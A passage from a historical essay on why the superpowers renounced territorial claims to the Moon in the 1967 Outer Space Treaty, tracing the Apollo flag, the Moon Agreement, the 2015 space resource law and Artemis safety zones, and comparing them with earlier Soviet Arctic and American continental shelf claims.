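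- **"Is not subject to national appropriation".** No state can make any part of space its own. The sentence describes the legal status of the place and has no exception for states that arrived early. The word "national" leaves room to argue about private owners, and the article does not mention material that someone has dug up, which later led to disputes over lunar resources.
- **"By claim of sovereignty".** A decree like Chile's of 1940 would have no effect on the Moon.
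- **"By means of use or occupation".** A country could staff a lunar base for fifty years without gaining the title that such a long presence might bring it on Earth.
- **"Or by any other means".** This covers whatever is left. Dembling and Arons list discovery, annexation and contiguity among the grounds on which states had claimed land on Earth. Symbolic acts such as leaving a pennant also fall under this phrase.

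States keep some rights. In the American draft, a country retained ownership of anything it landed or built on a celestial body, and authority over its people there. The treaty preserves this principle, so a state can own its base but not the ground beneath it.

The drafters used the Antarctic Treaty as a model for much of the Outer Space Treaty, but not for its rule on ownership. In the terms used for Antarctica, Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty is mostly a reservation, because the parties froze the claims question without giving up anything they already had. When they signed it in December 1959, Eisenhower explained that the "legal status quo there will be maintained" (*Statement by the President Concerning the Antarctic Treaty*). The Outer Space Treaty is a renunciation. It protects no earlier claims or bases of claim, and it does not let a party reserve its position on anyone else's.

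The difference probably arose because nobody had yet claimed anything in space. In Antarctica, seven governments refused to surrender their claims, so if the United States and the Soviet Union had given up their own rights, the seven would still have kept theirs. On the Moon, every country could make the same promise and end up in the same legal position, which was what Eisenhower had meant by low barriers.

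The renunciation is not strictly permanent. Under both the American draft and the final treaty, a country could give notice to withdraw once the treaty had been in force for a year, and the withdrawal would take effect a year after the notice. Until its withdrawal takes effect, a party may not claim any part of space.

### American motives

The fear that the Soviets would land first and claim the Moon appears in both public speeches and government papers. In September 1962, nine months after Resolution 1721, President Kennedy promised that Americans would not see space "governed by a hostile flag of conquest" (quoted in Platoff 1993, *Where No Flag Has Gone Before*). He evidently thought the resolution had not removed the danger. In a 1966 position paper, the State Department warned that lunar claims "would extend existing conflicts beyond the confines of earth" and restrict access, research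 and exploitation.

The department wanted to keep the Moon open to Americans whoever landed first. It had wanted the same kind of access in Antarctica, but the Soviet Union had stations there before the treaty. The United States could agree on rules for the Moon before either side had anything there to defend.

Reconnaissance satellites gave Washington another reason to keep countries from claiming space. If a state owned the space above it as it owns its airspace, it could treat a spy satellite as an intruder. The Soviet Union had objected to American reconnaissance from orbit. A rule that barred ownership of any part of space and let everyone use it protected the satellites.

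But this explains the resolutions of 1961 and 1963 better than the treaty. In 1966 the Americans asked only for a rule about celestial bodies, and the Soviets wanted to cover the rest of space as well. The satellites did matter in the Senate, where officials assured members that the treaty would not prevent observation from orbit. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, expected to need more such observation to check that Moscow was complying.

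Arms control mattered more to the timing. The war in Vietnam was escalating, and Rusk told Goldberg that a quick agreement would show the superpowers could cooperate "even in the face of the Vietnam conflict". Many people at the time valued the treaty mainly for its military rules. An article from those years, reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal (2017), singles out as outstanding the ban on weapons of mass destruction in space, the ban on bases and weapons tests on celestial bodies, and the right to visit one another's lunar stations, but not the renunciation of territory.

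There is less evidence that the United States renounced the Moon to save money. Eisenhower spoke in 1960 of a "dangerous and sterile competition" in space, but he meant an arms race. Signing the treaty did not make the Apollo programme cheaper, because the country was going to the Moon anyway. It may have spared the government the later expense of keeping people there to hold a claim, an expense Eisenhower had once worried about in Antarctica, but this argument does not appear in any of the American statements of 1966.

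The new states influenced the public case for the treaty. Eisenhower opened his 1960 speech by welcoming the latest UN members, most of them African, and warned them against becoming the tools of an "imperialistic power". A lunar claim would have made that warning harder to deliver. In 1966 American officials also wanted to keep poorer countries from gathering support for rules such as a duty to share space technology, which would have been a much larger concession than renouncing territory.

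Buono gives ideas a larger role, arguing that the treaty grew out of decades of writing in which lawyers, scientists and novelists imagined space as a place without war or empire. Andrew Haley, an American attorney who helped found space law, opposed extending the law of conquest to space and told his colleagues to consider what had happened to the American Indians. William Hyman, a New York lawyer, drafted a "Magna Carta of Space" in 1961 that would have made celestial bodies the common property of all people.

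These writers helped make a lunar claim look old-fashioned before anyone could attempt one. Their influence on policy is harder to establish. Governments ignored the more ambitious proposals, including Haley's independent world authority for space and Hyman's permanent ban on war there. Governments did adopt the ban on territorial claims, but it also suited their interests.

### Soviet motives

No Soviet minutes like the American ones are available for this decision, so Soviet motives again have to be inferred mostly from what the government did.

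The Soviet Union had as much reason as Washington to fear that the other side would land first. According to a NASA collection of documents, it decided in 1964 to carry out a lunar landing programme. It was still in the race when it signed the treaty and could not know that it would lose. Its 1966 draft banned appropriation, as the American one did, and covered more of space. This is equally consistent with wanting to prevent an American claim and with having no interest in territory, as Topchiev had suggested in 1959.

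The Soviet government also distrusted private business in space, and in a 1962 draft declaration it proposed that only states should be active there. The compromise, summarised in ASIL's *Beyond National Jurisdiction*, allows private bodies to operate but makes their governments responsible for them. This dispute was about who could act in space, not who could own it. The phrase "national appropriation" in Article II would have been an odd choice if the Soviets had wanted to use it against private companies.

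Reaching the Moon brought prestige, and claiming it would have added little. After Luna 2, the Soviet press presented the flight as proof that Soviet science and communism were superior, according to a New York Times report that Vice quotes. Moscow could use this success in Africa and Asia, but a claim would have exposed it to the same charge of imperialism that Soviet writers had made against countries claiming parts of Antarctica.

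The Soviet wish for equal treatment showed most clearly in the negotiations. Gromyko complained of "discrimination against the Soviet Union" over tracking stations, and his delegates insisted on reciprocity for visits. The treaty gave the Soviet Union the same rights and duties as the United States and made it one of the three governments responsible for the official copies. The Soviets helped write the space treaty from the start, after spending nine years demanding a part in the Antarctic settlement.

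They may also have considered the expense. Khrushchev once told foreign journalists that the Soviet Union did not want to compete in sending people to the Moon without thorough preparation, and that "it is good enough on earth". A report reposted on the website Real Time 1960s described this as a sign of second thoughts about the expense, but the Soviet government started its landing programme anyway.

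### What the promise cost

In January 1967 neither country could put a person on the Moon, let alone keep one there, so an ordinary claim would have failed the legal tests even without the treaty. Critics noticed this immediately. The Chicago Tribune saw "nothing to gain" from a military base on the Moon, and the New York Times called the treaty's benefits "more psychological than practical".

In the 1980s, the historian Walter McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space. In a passage that Buono quotes, he mocked the diplomats for celebrating as if they had stopped "squads of astro- and cosmonauts, armed with flags, ray guns, and theodolites" from fighting a colonial war. The political scientist Everett Dolman calls the negotiations a contest over "who could out-cooperate whom".

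Soviet missile tests support their view. Two days before the signing, the Soviet Union carried out its first fully successful test of a fractional orbital bombardment system, a missile that goes part of the way around the Earth before dropping its warhead. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, said later that year that the system did not break the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, because the missile never completed a full circuit. Both governments were prepared to read a rule narrowly when it would otherwise have restricted a weapon. The Soviets stopped testing the system in 1971, but a Russian military report of 1991 attributed this to American weakness in missile defence, not to international law.

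If the treaty banned only what nobody could do and allowed what someone could, then the superpowers sacrificed nothing by signing it, and good publicity is enough to explain why they renounced the Moon. On this view, both governments were praised for renouncing land they could not have held, kept the satellites and missiles they wanted, and could withdraw on a year's notice if the Moon ever became valuable.

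This argument is weaker on territory than on weapons. If lunar land had simply been worthless to them, the two governments could have reserved the right to claim it without losing anything, as they had just done in Antarctica. Instead each gave up that right, which makes sense if each cared about what the other might do with it.

If each side thought it had an even chance of being the first to hold ground on the Moon, it would prefer a ban as long as it expected to lose more from its rival's ownership than it would gain from its own. It would give up its chance of owning the land to protect itself against its rival owning it. This trade makes sense only while the outcome is uncertain, because a country sure of winning has less reason to accept a ban. This may be why American officials were so anxious to sign before a landing. Dolman's own description fits this reading, since he also thinks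 the treaty gave the United States time and "checked Soviet expansion", which would mean it had a practical effect.

The treaty also meant that, as in Antarctica after 1961, neither side could strengthen a claim to the Moon by what it did there, and neither needed to plan its activities around ownership. Two years later, according to Platoff, NASA officials choosing symbols for the first landing had instructions to avoid any impression of "taking possession of the moon". They treated the promise as a real limit even though their country was about to get there first.

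No court could enforce the treaty, so officials expected states to comply for the sake of their reputations. Wheeler told the Senate that "psychological and world opinion factors" would hold back a state thinking of breaking it. According to the article in The Foreign Service Journal, the Soviets were also far more reluctant to violate treaties than UN resolutions. When the new missile caused alarm in 1967, the National Security Council's staff advised against accusing Moscow of a breach on weak evidence, because doing so would damage the treaty's standing in the world. Their advice suggests that they thought the treaty was worth protecting.

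Buono takes a middle position, calling the treaty a "sober compromise" that was neither empty nor a reliable barrier against the Cold War. He points out that four more space agreements grew out of it by 1984. The evidence suggests that the two sides gave up little by renouncing territory in 1967, because neither could hold land on the Moon. But the promise still meant something, because both were spending heavily to get there and neither knew who would arrive first. A country that became able to occupy the Moon and keep others away would give up more by keeping the promise.

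## The Apollo flag, and what the United States kept without a claim

In July 1969 the United States became the only country that could land people on the Moon. It had signed the Outer Space Treaty two and a half years earlier, promising not to claim any of the Moon, and NASA officials spent the months before the landing making sure nobody would mistake the American flag for a claim. The treaty left other questions open, including who would own the rocks the astronauts brought home and who could use the ground around a lunar base.

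### Choosing the flag

Some members of Congress had long expected the first country on the Moon to plant its own flag there. Early in 1961 Overton Brooks, who chaired the House committee on space, said he did not want to find the hammer and sickle on a lunar peak, according to History News Network's *Fifty Years After the Moon Landing, Recalling One Small Misstep*. But in his inaugural address in January 1969, President Nixon spoke of sharing new worlds instead of conquering them. Platoff writes that NASA officials noticed the tone of the speech, and that some people at the agency discussed using a United Nations flag.

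On 25 February Thomas Paine, NASA's acting administrator, appointed a Committee on Symbolic Activities for the First Lunar Landing and put Willis Shapley, another senior official, in charge. Paine wanted the symbols to present the landing as a step forward for all mankind "that has been accomplished by the United States". He told the committee to avoid any impression that the country was taking possession of the Moon, and not to endanger the crew or interfere with their work.

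The committee considered an American flag, a set of miniature flags of all nations and a commemorative marker. It also considered making a flag out of the solar wind experiment, a Swiss device for collecting particles from the Sun. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, NASA's leaders also discussed planting the United Nations flag next to the American one. U. Alexis Johnson, a senior diplomat, urged Paine to choose symbols that would encourage other countries to "identify their interests in the exploration of space with our own".

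Many members of Congress disliked the idea of a United Nations flag. Robert Michel of Illinois said that planting any flag but the American one would be "a travesty and a double cross" to the astronauts. Joe Evins of Tennessee argued that Americans had earned the honour through their skill and daring, though he wanted the flag to mark a peaceful venture and not a conquest. Burt Talcott of California granted that another flag might have "some nice international implications", but he predicted "a great reduction in funds for NASA" if the agency used one.

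The committee recommended the American flag alone, and NASA informed Congress of the decision on 10 June. Platoff presents the choice as the committee's own advice, while Buono stresses the pressure from Congress. Both may be right, because NASA depended on Congress for funding and members had been passing on constituents' letters about flags since January.

The committee put its international message on a plaque attached to the lunar lander. The inscription states that "men from the planet Earth" came "in peace for all mankind". The first design included an American flag, which NASA replaced with pictures of the Earth's two hemispheres. The astronauts also left a small silicon disc with messages from the leaders of more than seventy countries, and medals in memory of two Soviet cosmonauts. They carried miniature flags of the United Nations members to the Moon and back as gifts for heads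 of state.

The American flag was ordinary nylon and cost $5.50. Armstrong and Aldrin could push the pole only six to nine inches into the ground. Two days before the launch, NASA stated in *FLAG* (1969), a picture caption dated 14 July, that planting the flag was symbolic and "does not constitute a territorial claim by the United States". No government formally protested. Martin Menter, an Air Force lawyer, said the gesture "legally means nothing".

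Flags are poor evidence of what a government intends. In 1947 Byrd dropped the flags of all United Nations members at the South Pole while the navy was quietly trying to extend American sovereignty in Antarctica. The United States later planted only its own flag on the Moon, which it had already promised not to own.

### The clause in the NASA law

On 10 June, the day NASA announced its decision, the House added an amendment by Richard Roudebush of Indiana to the agency's funding bill. He argued that "U.S. taxpayers paid for the trip". Negotiators from the House and the Senate agreed on the final wording on 4 November, and the bill became the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-119* (1969) on 18 November, four months after Apollo 11 landed and the day before Apollo 12 did.

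The law's title shows that it authorised appropriations, although Platoff calls it an appropriations bill. It set the amounts that Congress could later provide, including $1.69 billion for Apollo. Section 8 allows American crews to plant "the flag of the United States, and no other flag" on the Moon or any planet when the United States alone has paid for the mission. It adds that this is "a symbolic gesture of national pride in achievement" and not a declaration of national appropriation by claim of sovereignty. This disclaimer is in the act's words, although Buono credits it to NASA, which had made the same point in its own words in July.

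Time's *Off to the Moon Again* reported that the bill ordered astronauts to raise the flag soon after landing. In December, NASA's general counsel, Spencer Beresford, interpreted the bill less strictly. He noted that the House negotiators had agreed that crews need not plant a flag on every landing. The Apollo missions may have been exempt altogether, because other countries had helped pay for the programme. For instance, most of the governments that hosted tracking stations charged no rent, and the Swiss government had funded the solar wind experiment.

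Supporters of the clause wanted the United States to get credit for the landing, and they were willing to deny in the same sentence that it was taking land. In 1960, by contrast, Senator Engle and his allies had demanded most of Antarctica. The difference is due partly to the 1967 treaty, which had already ruled out such claims on the Moon, and partly to how briefly American crews would stay there, a few days at most.

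Dean Rusk, who had recently retired as Secretary of State, saw the landing as another example of American restraint. He wrote that the United States had emerged from the Second World War with unmatched power and had not used it for "imperialist adventure". He was publicly praising his own country, so his account is weak evidence of its motives.

### Rocks, equipment and ground

A state that owns territory can take what is in the ground, control what stands on it and decide who enters. The United States gave up any claim to own the Moon, but it kept part of each of these powers there.

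The samples that Armstrong brought back from the Moon became NASA's property, according to *Race for Space Law*, an article by Ari, a pseudonymous writer on China's foreign policy. In 1973 Nixon ordered fragments sent to 135 foreign heads of state and all fifty American states. He could give them away only because the United States owned them.

Ari asks whether these gifts helped create customary law, which forms only when states act out of a belief that the law requires it. Ari thinks Nixon probably felt no legal duty to share lunar material. The gifts therefore do not show that such material belongs to everyone. They are also weak support for the legality of mining, because governments that accepted a chip of rock from a scientific mission were not agreeing that a company could sell tonnes of lunar ice.

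American officials had been thinking about larger quantities for years. From 1962 NASA held annual meetings of a working group on extraterrestrial resources, with members from the Air Force, the Army's engineers and the federal Bureau of Mines. According to Buono, the Bureau's scientists began developing ways in 1965 to extract water and air from lunar rock and build shelters for miners. Westinghouse and Northrop designed drills. This work was under way while Goldberg negotiated the ban on national appropriation.

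The officials said they wanted lunar materials only for use in space. "Even if we found pure platinum on the moon," one research director at the Bureau said, "it would cost too much to bring it back." For this, the United States needed permission to dig and to keep what it dug up, and it assumed it had both.

The United States could keep its equipment without claiming territory, because under the Outer Space Treaty a state retains ownership of what it lands and jurisdiction over it. The flag, the plaque and the lower half of the lander are still American property. Congress added protection for the equipment in the One Small Step to Protect Human Heritage in Space Act, which became law on 31 December 2020. According to collectSPACE's *New law is first to protect Apollo sites from future moon missions* (2021), American companies and others that work with NASA on lunar missions must avoid disturbing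 the hardware at the Apollo sites.

Congress chose a narrow method, making good behaviour at the Apollo sites a condition of working with NASA. It did not declare the sites American or forbid other countries to visit them, so a Chinese crew with no ties to NASA could still drive up to the Apollo 11 lander. The treaty promises every state "free access to all areas of celestial bodies" (Time, 2016). But protecting a lander requires some control over the ground around it, because visitors could damage it with their rockets or wheels. Anyone who agrees to protect the hardware therefore agrees to keep a certain distance.

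The same is true of a working base. It takes up ground for as long as it stands, and nobody else can build there. This hardly mattered for a few days in 1969, but it matters much more for a permanent base next to a deposit of ice.

### Refusing the Moon Agreement

The Soviet Union tried to close part of this gap in 1971 by proposing a separate treaty on the Moon. Its draft barred states, companies and individuals from owning "the surface or subsoil of the Moon", and barred anyone from selling or leasing any part of it. The United States joined the talks and submitted its own draft. The General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement in December 1979 without a vote. The final text describes the Moon's resources as the "common heritage of mankind".

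Governments disagreed about what this phrase meant. Many developing countries understood it as common ownership. The Sri Lankan ambassador, M. C. W. Pinto, had said that minerals on the deep seabed belonged to every country in undivided shares, so anyone who removed them was taking his property. On this view, a state would need the others' consent to mine the Moon. American diplomats saw less of an obstacle to mining. A State Department aide said that people could still "make a buck off the moon" if there was any money in it.

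The opposition first came from outside the government. The L-5 Society, which wanted people to settle in space, hired the lawyer Leigh Ratiner to argue against the agreement before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Ratiner said no company would invest billions of dollars in a lunar mine before it knew the rules. Alexander Haig, then president of the aerospace company United Technologies, told the State Department that poorer countries wanted to redistribute the world's wealth and obtain Western technology as a right.

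Two leading senators, Jacob Javits and Frank Church, objected to the Moon Agreement on strategic grounds. They wrote that the United States relied on private companies, while the Soviet Union could exploit the Moon through its state programme and call it science. In their view, a rule that treated both countries alike would hold back only the United States. President Reagan's administration opposed the agreement from 1981, and no president has sent it to the Senate. It took effect in 1984 for the few countries that had ratified it. The Soviet Union, which had proposed the first draft with strict rules on property, never joined either.

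In 1967 no senator voted against giving up the right to claim lunar territory. A proposal to give up lunar minerals met strong resistance in 1980, although nobody could yet mine them. The opponents cared more about access and future profit than about owning territory. They were also keeping an option open, as Eisenhower had done in Antarctica in 1956. The United States accepted a ban on Antarctic mining in 1991, but it has never accepted a similar limit on the Moon.

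Critics at the time called this an "informal" empire, according to Buono. The United Fruit Company had grown bananas in Guatemala without Washington needing to annex the country, and on this reasoning American companies could exploit the Moon without an American claim. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the Moon has no government that could grant land to a company and take it back, as Guatemala's could. A mining company there would depend on its home state to recognise its property and defend it against rivals, and that state would then be doing much of what a sovereign does.

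### The law of 2015

Congress gave companies that recognition on 25 November 2015. The U.S. Code's *Asteroid resource and space resource rights* allows an American citizen who recovers a space resource commercially to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" it, in accordance with applicable law, including the country's international obligations. A space resource is any non-living resource in space, including water and minerals, according to the U.S. Code's *Space Resource Commercial Exploration and Utilization* (2023).

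The *U.S. Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act* (2015), which created this right, also contains a "Disclaimer of extraterritorial sovereignty". Congress had done the same in 1969, when it ordered that the U.S. flag be planted on the Moon and denied that this was a claim. Unlike planting a flag, however, mining a deposit leaves less of it for others.

Whether the 2015 law is compatible with Article II depends on what the article forbids. Ari describes two interpretations. Under the narrow one, a state may not take a celestial body as its territory but may use what is there. Under the wider one, the ban also covers resources, including those already extracted. Ari believes early drafts of the treaty support the wider interpretation.

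Defenders of the narrow interpretation usually compare space to the high seas, which nobody owns but where a fishing crew owns its catch. Diplomats already knew the comparison from Stevenson's remarks of 1961. Its weakness is that lunar ice, unlike fish, does not replenish itself. A company that takes all the ice from a crater has used up the main thing that made the crater valuable, which is almost as much as an owner of the land could do.

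Durrani (2019), in *Interpreting “Space Resources Obtained”*, argues that a state claims sovereignty when it confers property rights over space resources. The argument has force because a government normally grants only what is its own. To avoid this problem, the article proposes reading the law as covering only resources that someone has already obtained, which the text allows because the right applies to a resource "obtained". An American company would then have no right to a deposit merely from finding or mapping it, and could not object under this law if a Chinese company reached the same ice first.

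With that limit, the law is closer to a promise that the United States and its courts will treat the material American companies extract as theirs than to a grant of land. It does not bind other governments, but Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, and Japan and the United Arab Emirates have followed, according to *The New Space Race*, the Belfer Center's 2026 survey of space policy. The survey also reports that NASA arranged small purchases of regolith, the loose soil and rock on the Moon's surface, to build a legal record.

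The United States could not get its view into the Moon Agreement, so it used these purchases to try to establish that view through practice. If enough governments buy and sell lunar material and few object, the narrow interpretation may become the accepted one without any change to the treaty.

### The Artemis Accords and safety zones

The Artemis Accords are the widest part of that effort. They are non-binding principles for countries that want to take part in Artemis, the American programme to return people to the Moon. Seven countries joined the United States in signing them on 13 October 2020, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *President Signs Law Protecting Lunar Heritage Sites*. The Belfer Center counts more than 60 signatories. The signatories accept that countries can extract resources without breaking the Outer Space Treaty, and agree to protect historic sites such as the Apollo landing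 sites.

The Accords also provide for safety zones. A government that plans to work on the Moon tells other governments where it will operate and what kind of interference it wants to avoid. The others agree to coordinate with it before entering the area. The zone's size should fit the work, the zone should end when the work does, and everyone should respect the treaty's rule of free access.

The reasons for this are physical and legal. The Moon has no air to slow the dust and stones that a rocket engine throws up, so a spacecraft could damage a base even when landing a considerable distance away. The treaty also obliges states to act with "due regard" for one another's interests and to consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference. The Accords apply this general duty to a defined area.

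Unlike a territorial claim, a safety zone does not let the state that declares it own or sell the ground, or make laws for foreigners there. Others may enter after coordinating with that state. But the state running the base proposes the boundary, and nobody else has to approve it. The drafters could present the zone as temporary because they tied it to an activity, but a zone around a permanent base could last indefinitely.

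Russia and China have criticised the Accords. Ari describes them as sceptical of attempts to set precedents on a global matter without going through the United Nations. They have a point about procedure, since the United States turned to the Accords after failing to get what it wanted at the UN. They may disagree less with the Americans about substance. China and Russia are planning an International Lunar Research Station, which Ari reports is supposed to build with lunar soil and extract ice. If they do this, they will rely on the same freedom to use resources that the Americans assert.

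### "A keep-out zone"

American officials have also worried that a rival might declare such a zone first. On 31 July 2025, Sean Duffy, the transport secretary and NASA's acting administrator, signed a directive ordering the agency to speed up work on a nuclear reactor for the Moon. In the text, reproduced in NASA Watch's *Lets do nukes on the moon* (2025), he wrote that China and Russia had announced at least three times since March 2024 that they would jointly place a reactor there by the mid-2030s. He warned that the first country to do so "could potentially declare a keep-out zone", which might prevent the United States from setting up its planned base.

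The directive called for a reactor producing at least 100 kilowatts of electricity, ready for launch by the end of 2029. NASA had spent more than $200 million on such reactors since 2000 without coming close to flying one. Duffy considered letting the company that built the reactor own and operate it, and he encouraged designs with both civil and military uses. One practical reason he gave for the reactor was that a base needs power to get through the lunar night, which lasts about two weeks. That August, The Space Review reported, he said that the country was "in a race with China to the Moon" and could not have a base there without energy.

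Scientific American explained how a reactor could lead to what it called a "strategic lunar land grab". No state may own the ground, but states must not interfere with sensitive equipment that others have built. A reactor is among the most sensitive equipment, so its owner could ask for a wide area around it. But the duty of "due regard" also requires the owner to consider other countries' interest in the site, and the owner would find it hard to justify a zone much larger than safety required.

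Duffy offered no evidence that China or Russia planned to declare a keep-out zone. The Accords do not use that phrase, but to a rival's competitors, the zone he feared would be very similar to the safety zones the Accords allow. The State Department had a similar fear in 1966, but it responded by asking for a treaty before anyone reached the Moon. Duffy wanted to arrive first, which suggests that he did not trust the treaty's promise of free access to keep the best sites open.

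Those sites are near the Moon's south pole, where both sides expect to find water ice. In March 2026 Duffy's successor, Jared Isaacman, announced a plan to spend $20 billion over seven years on a base there, according to CBS News' *NASA unveils ambitious $20 billion plan to build moon base*. "This time, the goal is to stay," he said, and America would "never again give up the moon". He was speaking about a presence and did not mention title, though his words sound possessive.

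NASA divided the plan into three phases, according to Futurism's *NASA Announces Gigantic Armada of Moon Launches*. It would test landing sites until 2028, build the first infrastructure by 2032, and deliver habitats and other heavy equipment from 2033 to 2036. The reactor was originally planned for the last phase. A White House memo then moved the date up, possibly to 2030, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OSTP memo guides space nuclear plan*.

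| | United States | China and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Next crewed landing | 2028 | China aims to land by 2030 |
| Base | In phases until 2036 | By the mid-2030s |
| Reactor | Possibly by 2030 | By the mid-2030s |

In October 2026, NASA still planned to land a crew on the Moon in 2028, after practising docking with two commercial landers in Earth orbit in the summer of 2027, according to ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base and land astronauts* (2026). NASA also expected the first robotic launch for the base by the end of 2026. Isaacman said the race with China would be "much closer than it ever needed to be". In March he had called it a "great-power competition" whose outcome would be a matter of "months, not years", according to WDBO's *NASA aims to establish a permanent inhabited lunar base by 2033*.

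These dates may slip, as lunar schedules usually do. NASA receives about 0.4 per cent of the federal budget, compared with more than 4 per cent at the height of Apollo. But two rival groups now plan to stay in the same small region at about the same time, which neither superpower could do in 1969. Thailand and Senegal have avoided choosing between the groups by joining both the Accords and the Chinese-Russian station.

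### Lawful use or exclusion

The American position is consistent on paper. The United States has denied any claim to the Moon since 1967, including in the flag clause and the 2015 law. It treats extraction as a "use" that the treaty permits, and safety zones as a way to carry out duties that the treaty imposes. Every other country may also extract resources and set up safety zones. If China built a base under these rules, American crews would have to coordinate with it before landing nearby.

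The opposing view is that a country can appropriate territory in effect without claiming it. If one country puts a base beside the best ice, draws a zone around it, mines the deposit and never leaves, other countries cannot use the site, even if no country owns it. Article II rules out appropriation "by means of use or occupation" as well as by a claim of sovereignty, so a state cannot escape the ban just by not claiming sovereignty. Equal rules also don't help much if only two or three countries can reach the Moon and there are only a few good sites.

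The legal texts do not settle whether a safety zone amounts to a territorial claim, because both sides can cite the treaty. The conduct of the first state to run a permanent base will be better evidence. If another country asks to land nearby and the operator agrees on a time and a safe distance, the zone is a form of traffic control. If the operator refuses every request, or draws the boundary around ice it is not mining, it is in effect holding territory. Engineers can also check whether the zone is larger than safety requires by calculating how far dust will fly and how much shielding a reactor needs.

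In both cases the operator's restraint would depend partly on what it could enforce. In 1966, during the treaty negotiations, Time observed that nobody had found a way to station "a traffic cop or patrol vessels" on the Moon. This is still true, and for now a state that ignored a safety zone would risk protests and damaged equipment, but no police would stop it. The United States also needs partners for Artemis, and would find it harder to keep them if it used its zones to shut them out.

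Since 1969, the United States has insisted on its freedom to use the Moon whenever someone tried to limit it, but has never tried to recover the right to own it. This record makes the renunciation easier to understand. American officials lost little by giving up title because they expected to keep the rocks, the equipment and access to the ground. They would have more reason to regret that decision if a rival occupied the best sites first, which is the danger Duffy described in 2025.

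## Where the same powers did claim, and what the contrast shows

Antarctica and the Moon are both remote, empty and very hard to live on, so these two cases cannot show which of those features mattered. Other decisions by the same two governments offer a comparison. The Soviet Union claimed the islands north of its coast in 1926. In 1945 the United States claimed the oil and minerals of its continental shelf, the shallow seabed next to its shores. In 1970 President Nixon proposed that all countries, including his own, give up claims to the resources of the deeper seabed, but the proposal failed.

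### The Soviet decree of 1926

On 15 April 1926 the Soviet Union declared that all lands and islands between its northern coast and the North Pole were Soviet territory. The decree, quoted in Timtchenko's *The Russian Arctic Sectoral Concept* (1997), covered land "both discovered and which may be discovered in the future" and left out only what Moscow already recognised as foreign. Its eastern limit followed the line in the 1867 treaty by which Russia sold Alaska. In June 1925 Canada's interior minister had similarly claimed sovereignty up to the Pole.

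Moscow claimed some of the islands before anyone had found them, so it could not have known what they were worth. V. L. Lakhtine, a Soviet lawyer who wrote a book on Arctic rights in 1928, said the decree was meant to secure the northern coast against an enemy and to protect economic interests. Timtchenko thinks the aim was to keep other countries' scientists and businesses from expanding there. On either account, the islands mattered mainly because foreigners might use them.

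Foreigners had already shown interest in the Arctic. Stefansson's party had raised the British flag on Wrangel Island in 1921, and Amundsen was preparing another polar flight when the Soviet Union issued its decree. The Press' *Polar Flight* (1926), a short cable printed in New Zealand that April, linked the decree to his expedition. Two years earlier, Hughes had responded to Norway's plans for Amundsen by denying that anyone could own Arctic land, whereas the Soviet Union responded to foreign interest by claiming the land first.

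The decree cost almost nothing, because it did not depend on anyone living on the islands, and the expense came later. By 1935 the jurist E. B. Pashukanis could cite stations and settlements on Franz Josef Land, Severnaya Zemlya and Wrangel Island, along with icebreakers, aircraft and the opening of the Northern Sea Route along the Siberian coast, as evidence of "rather effective occupation". But the Soviet Union would have wanted much of this for shipping anyway, so the claim probably added little expense.

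Other countries accepted the result. Muntean describes territorial claims in the Arctic as generally uncontested and finds no significant dispute over land there today. According to the reference article *Territorial Sovereignty in the Arctic*, long, undisturbed possession can make a doubtful title valid. The article predicted that this rule would matter especially for the Soviet and Canadian islands.

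The Soviet government also claimed less than some of its lawyers wanted. One of them, Lakhtine, wanted to add fixed ice and the air above the whole sector, but the government never officially claimed even the open sea there. American warships entered the sector in 1957, from 1963 to 1965 and in 1967. From 1937 the Soviet Union ran scientific stations on drifting ice, which carried them through the sectors of all the Arctic countries. It owned the islands near its coast and worked freely in the rest of the Arctic, much as it later worked in Antarctica, where it owned nothing.

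Russia still relies on the 1926 decree. In 1990 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on a sea boundary along the 1867 line, and President Putin's 2014 decree defining the Russian Arctic refers to the islands claimed in 1926, according to Marine Link (2014).

### The continental shelf, 1945

Interior Secretary Harold Ickes suggested in June 1943 that the United States take control of the resources of its continental shelf. President Roosevelt approved the plan on 31 March 1945, shortly before his death, when he signed the memorandum *Resources of the Continental Shelf and Coastal Fisheries* (1945) from Ickes and the acting Secretary of State. President Truman issued the proclamation on 28 September.

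Truman (1945) declared that the United States regarded the natural resources of the continental shelf as "appertaining to the United States, subject to its jurisdiction and control". The water above remained high seas, open to all ships. This was not strictly a territorial claim, because Truman asserted rights over the resources and not sovereignty over the seabed. But nobody else could take the oil without American permission, which was most of what an owner would have wanted. In 2015 Congress also recognized rights to resources in space without claiming sovereignty there, but only for resources that a company has recovered, while Truman claimed deposits that nobody had yet found.

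The government had good reason to expect oil. Companies were already pumping it near the California shore, and the salt domes that held oil in Texas continued under the Gulf of Mexico. The White House estimated the shelf at 750,000 square miles and said equipment developed during the war now made it possible to explore beyond the three-mile limit of American waters. The proclamation called extraction "already practicable" or soon to be. When Eisenhower asked about Antarctic resources eleven years later, his scientific adviser could tell him very little.

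The United States could also hold the shelf with little extra effort, because it already guarded the coast and did not have to settle anyone there or keep a garrison. Truman argued, as part of his legal case, that work on the shelf depended on "cooperation and protection from the shore". A foreign company could hardly run an oil well off Texas for long against the wishes of the American government.

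No rival was drilling there yet, but officials could imagine one doing so. In May 1945 Eugene Dooman of the State Department explained the policy to Anatoli Gromov, a Soviet diplomat. According to Dooman's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1945), the United States worried that wells farther out could drain oil from pools beneath its own territory, and it wanted some control over foreigners working close to its shores.

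Dooman then invited the Soviet Union to adopt the same policy at the same time, because he thought it would suit Soviet interests too. In 1958, by contrast, the Joint Chiefs wanted to claim Antarctic land partly because they expected a Soviet claim. A Soviet claim to the shelf off Siberia took nothing from the United States, but in Antarctica the two countries would have been dividing the same land.

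Washington also asked friendly governments for their views. The British feared that some nationalist government in Europe might copy a companion policy on fisheries. When Dooman asked about the shelf, a British diplomat guessed that London had "very little interest in the matter". Most of the delay came from inside the American government. In June 1945, Ickes complained that two presidents had approved the policy and that the time for "obstruction" should be over (*The Secretary of the Interior (Ickes) to the Secretary of State*, 1945).

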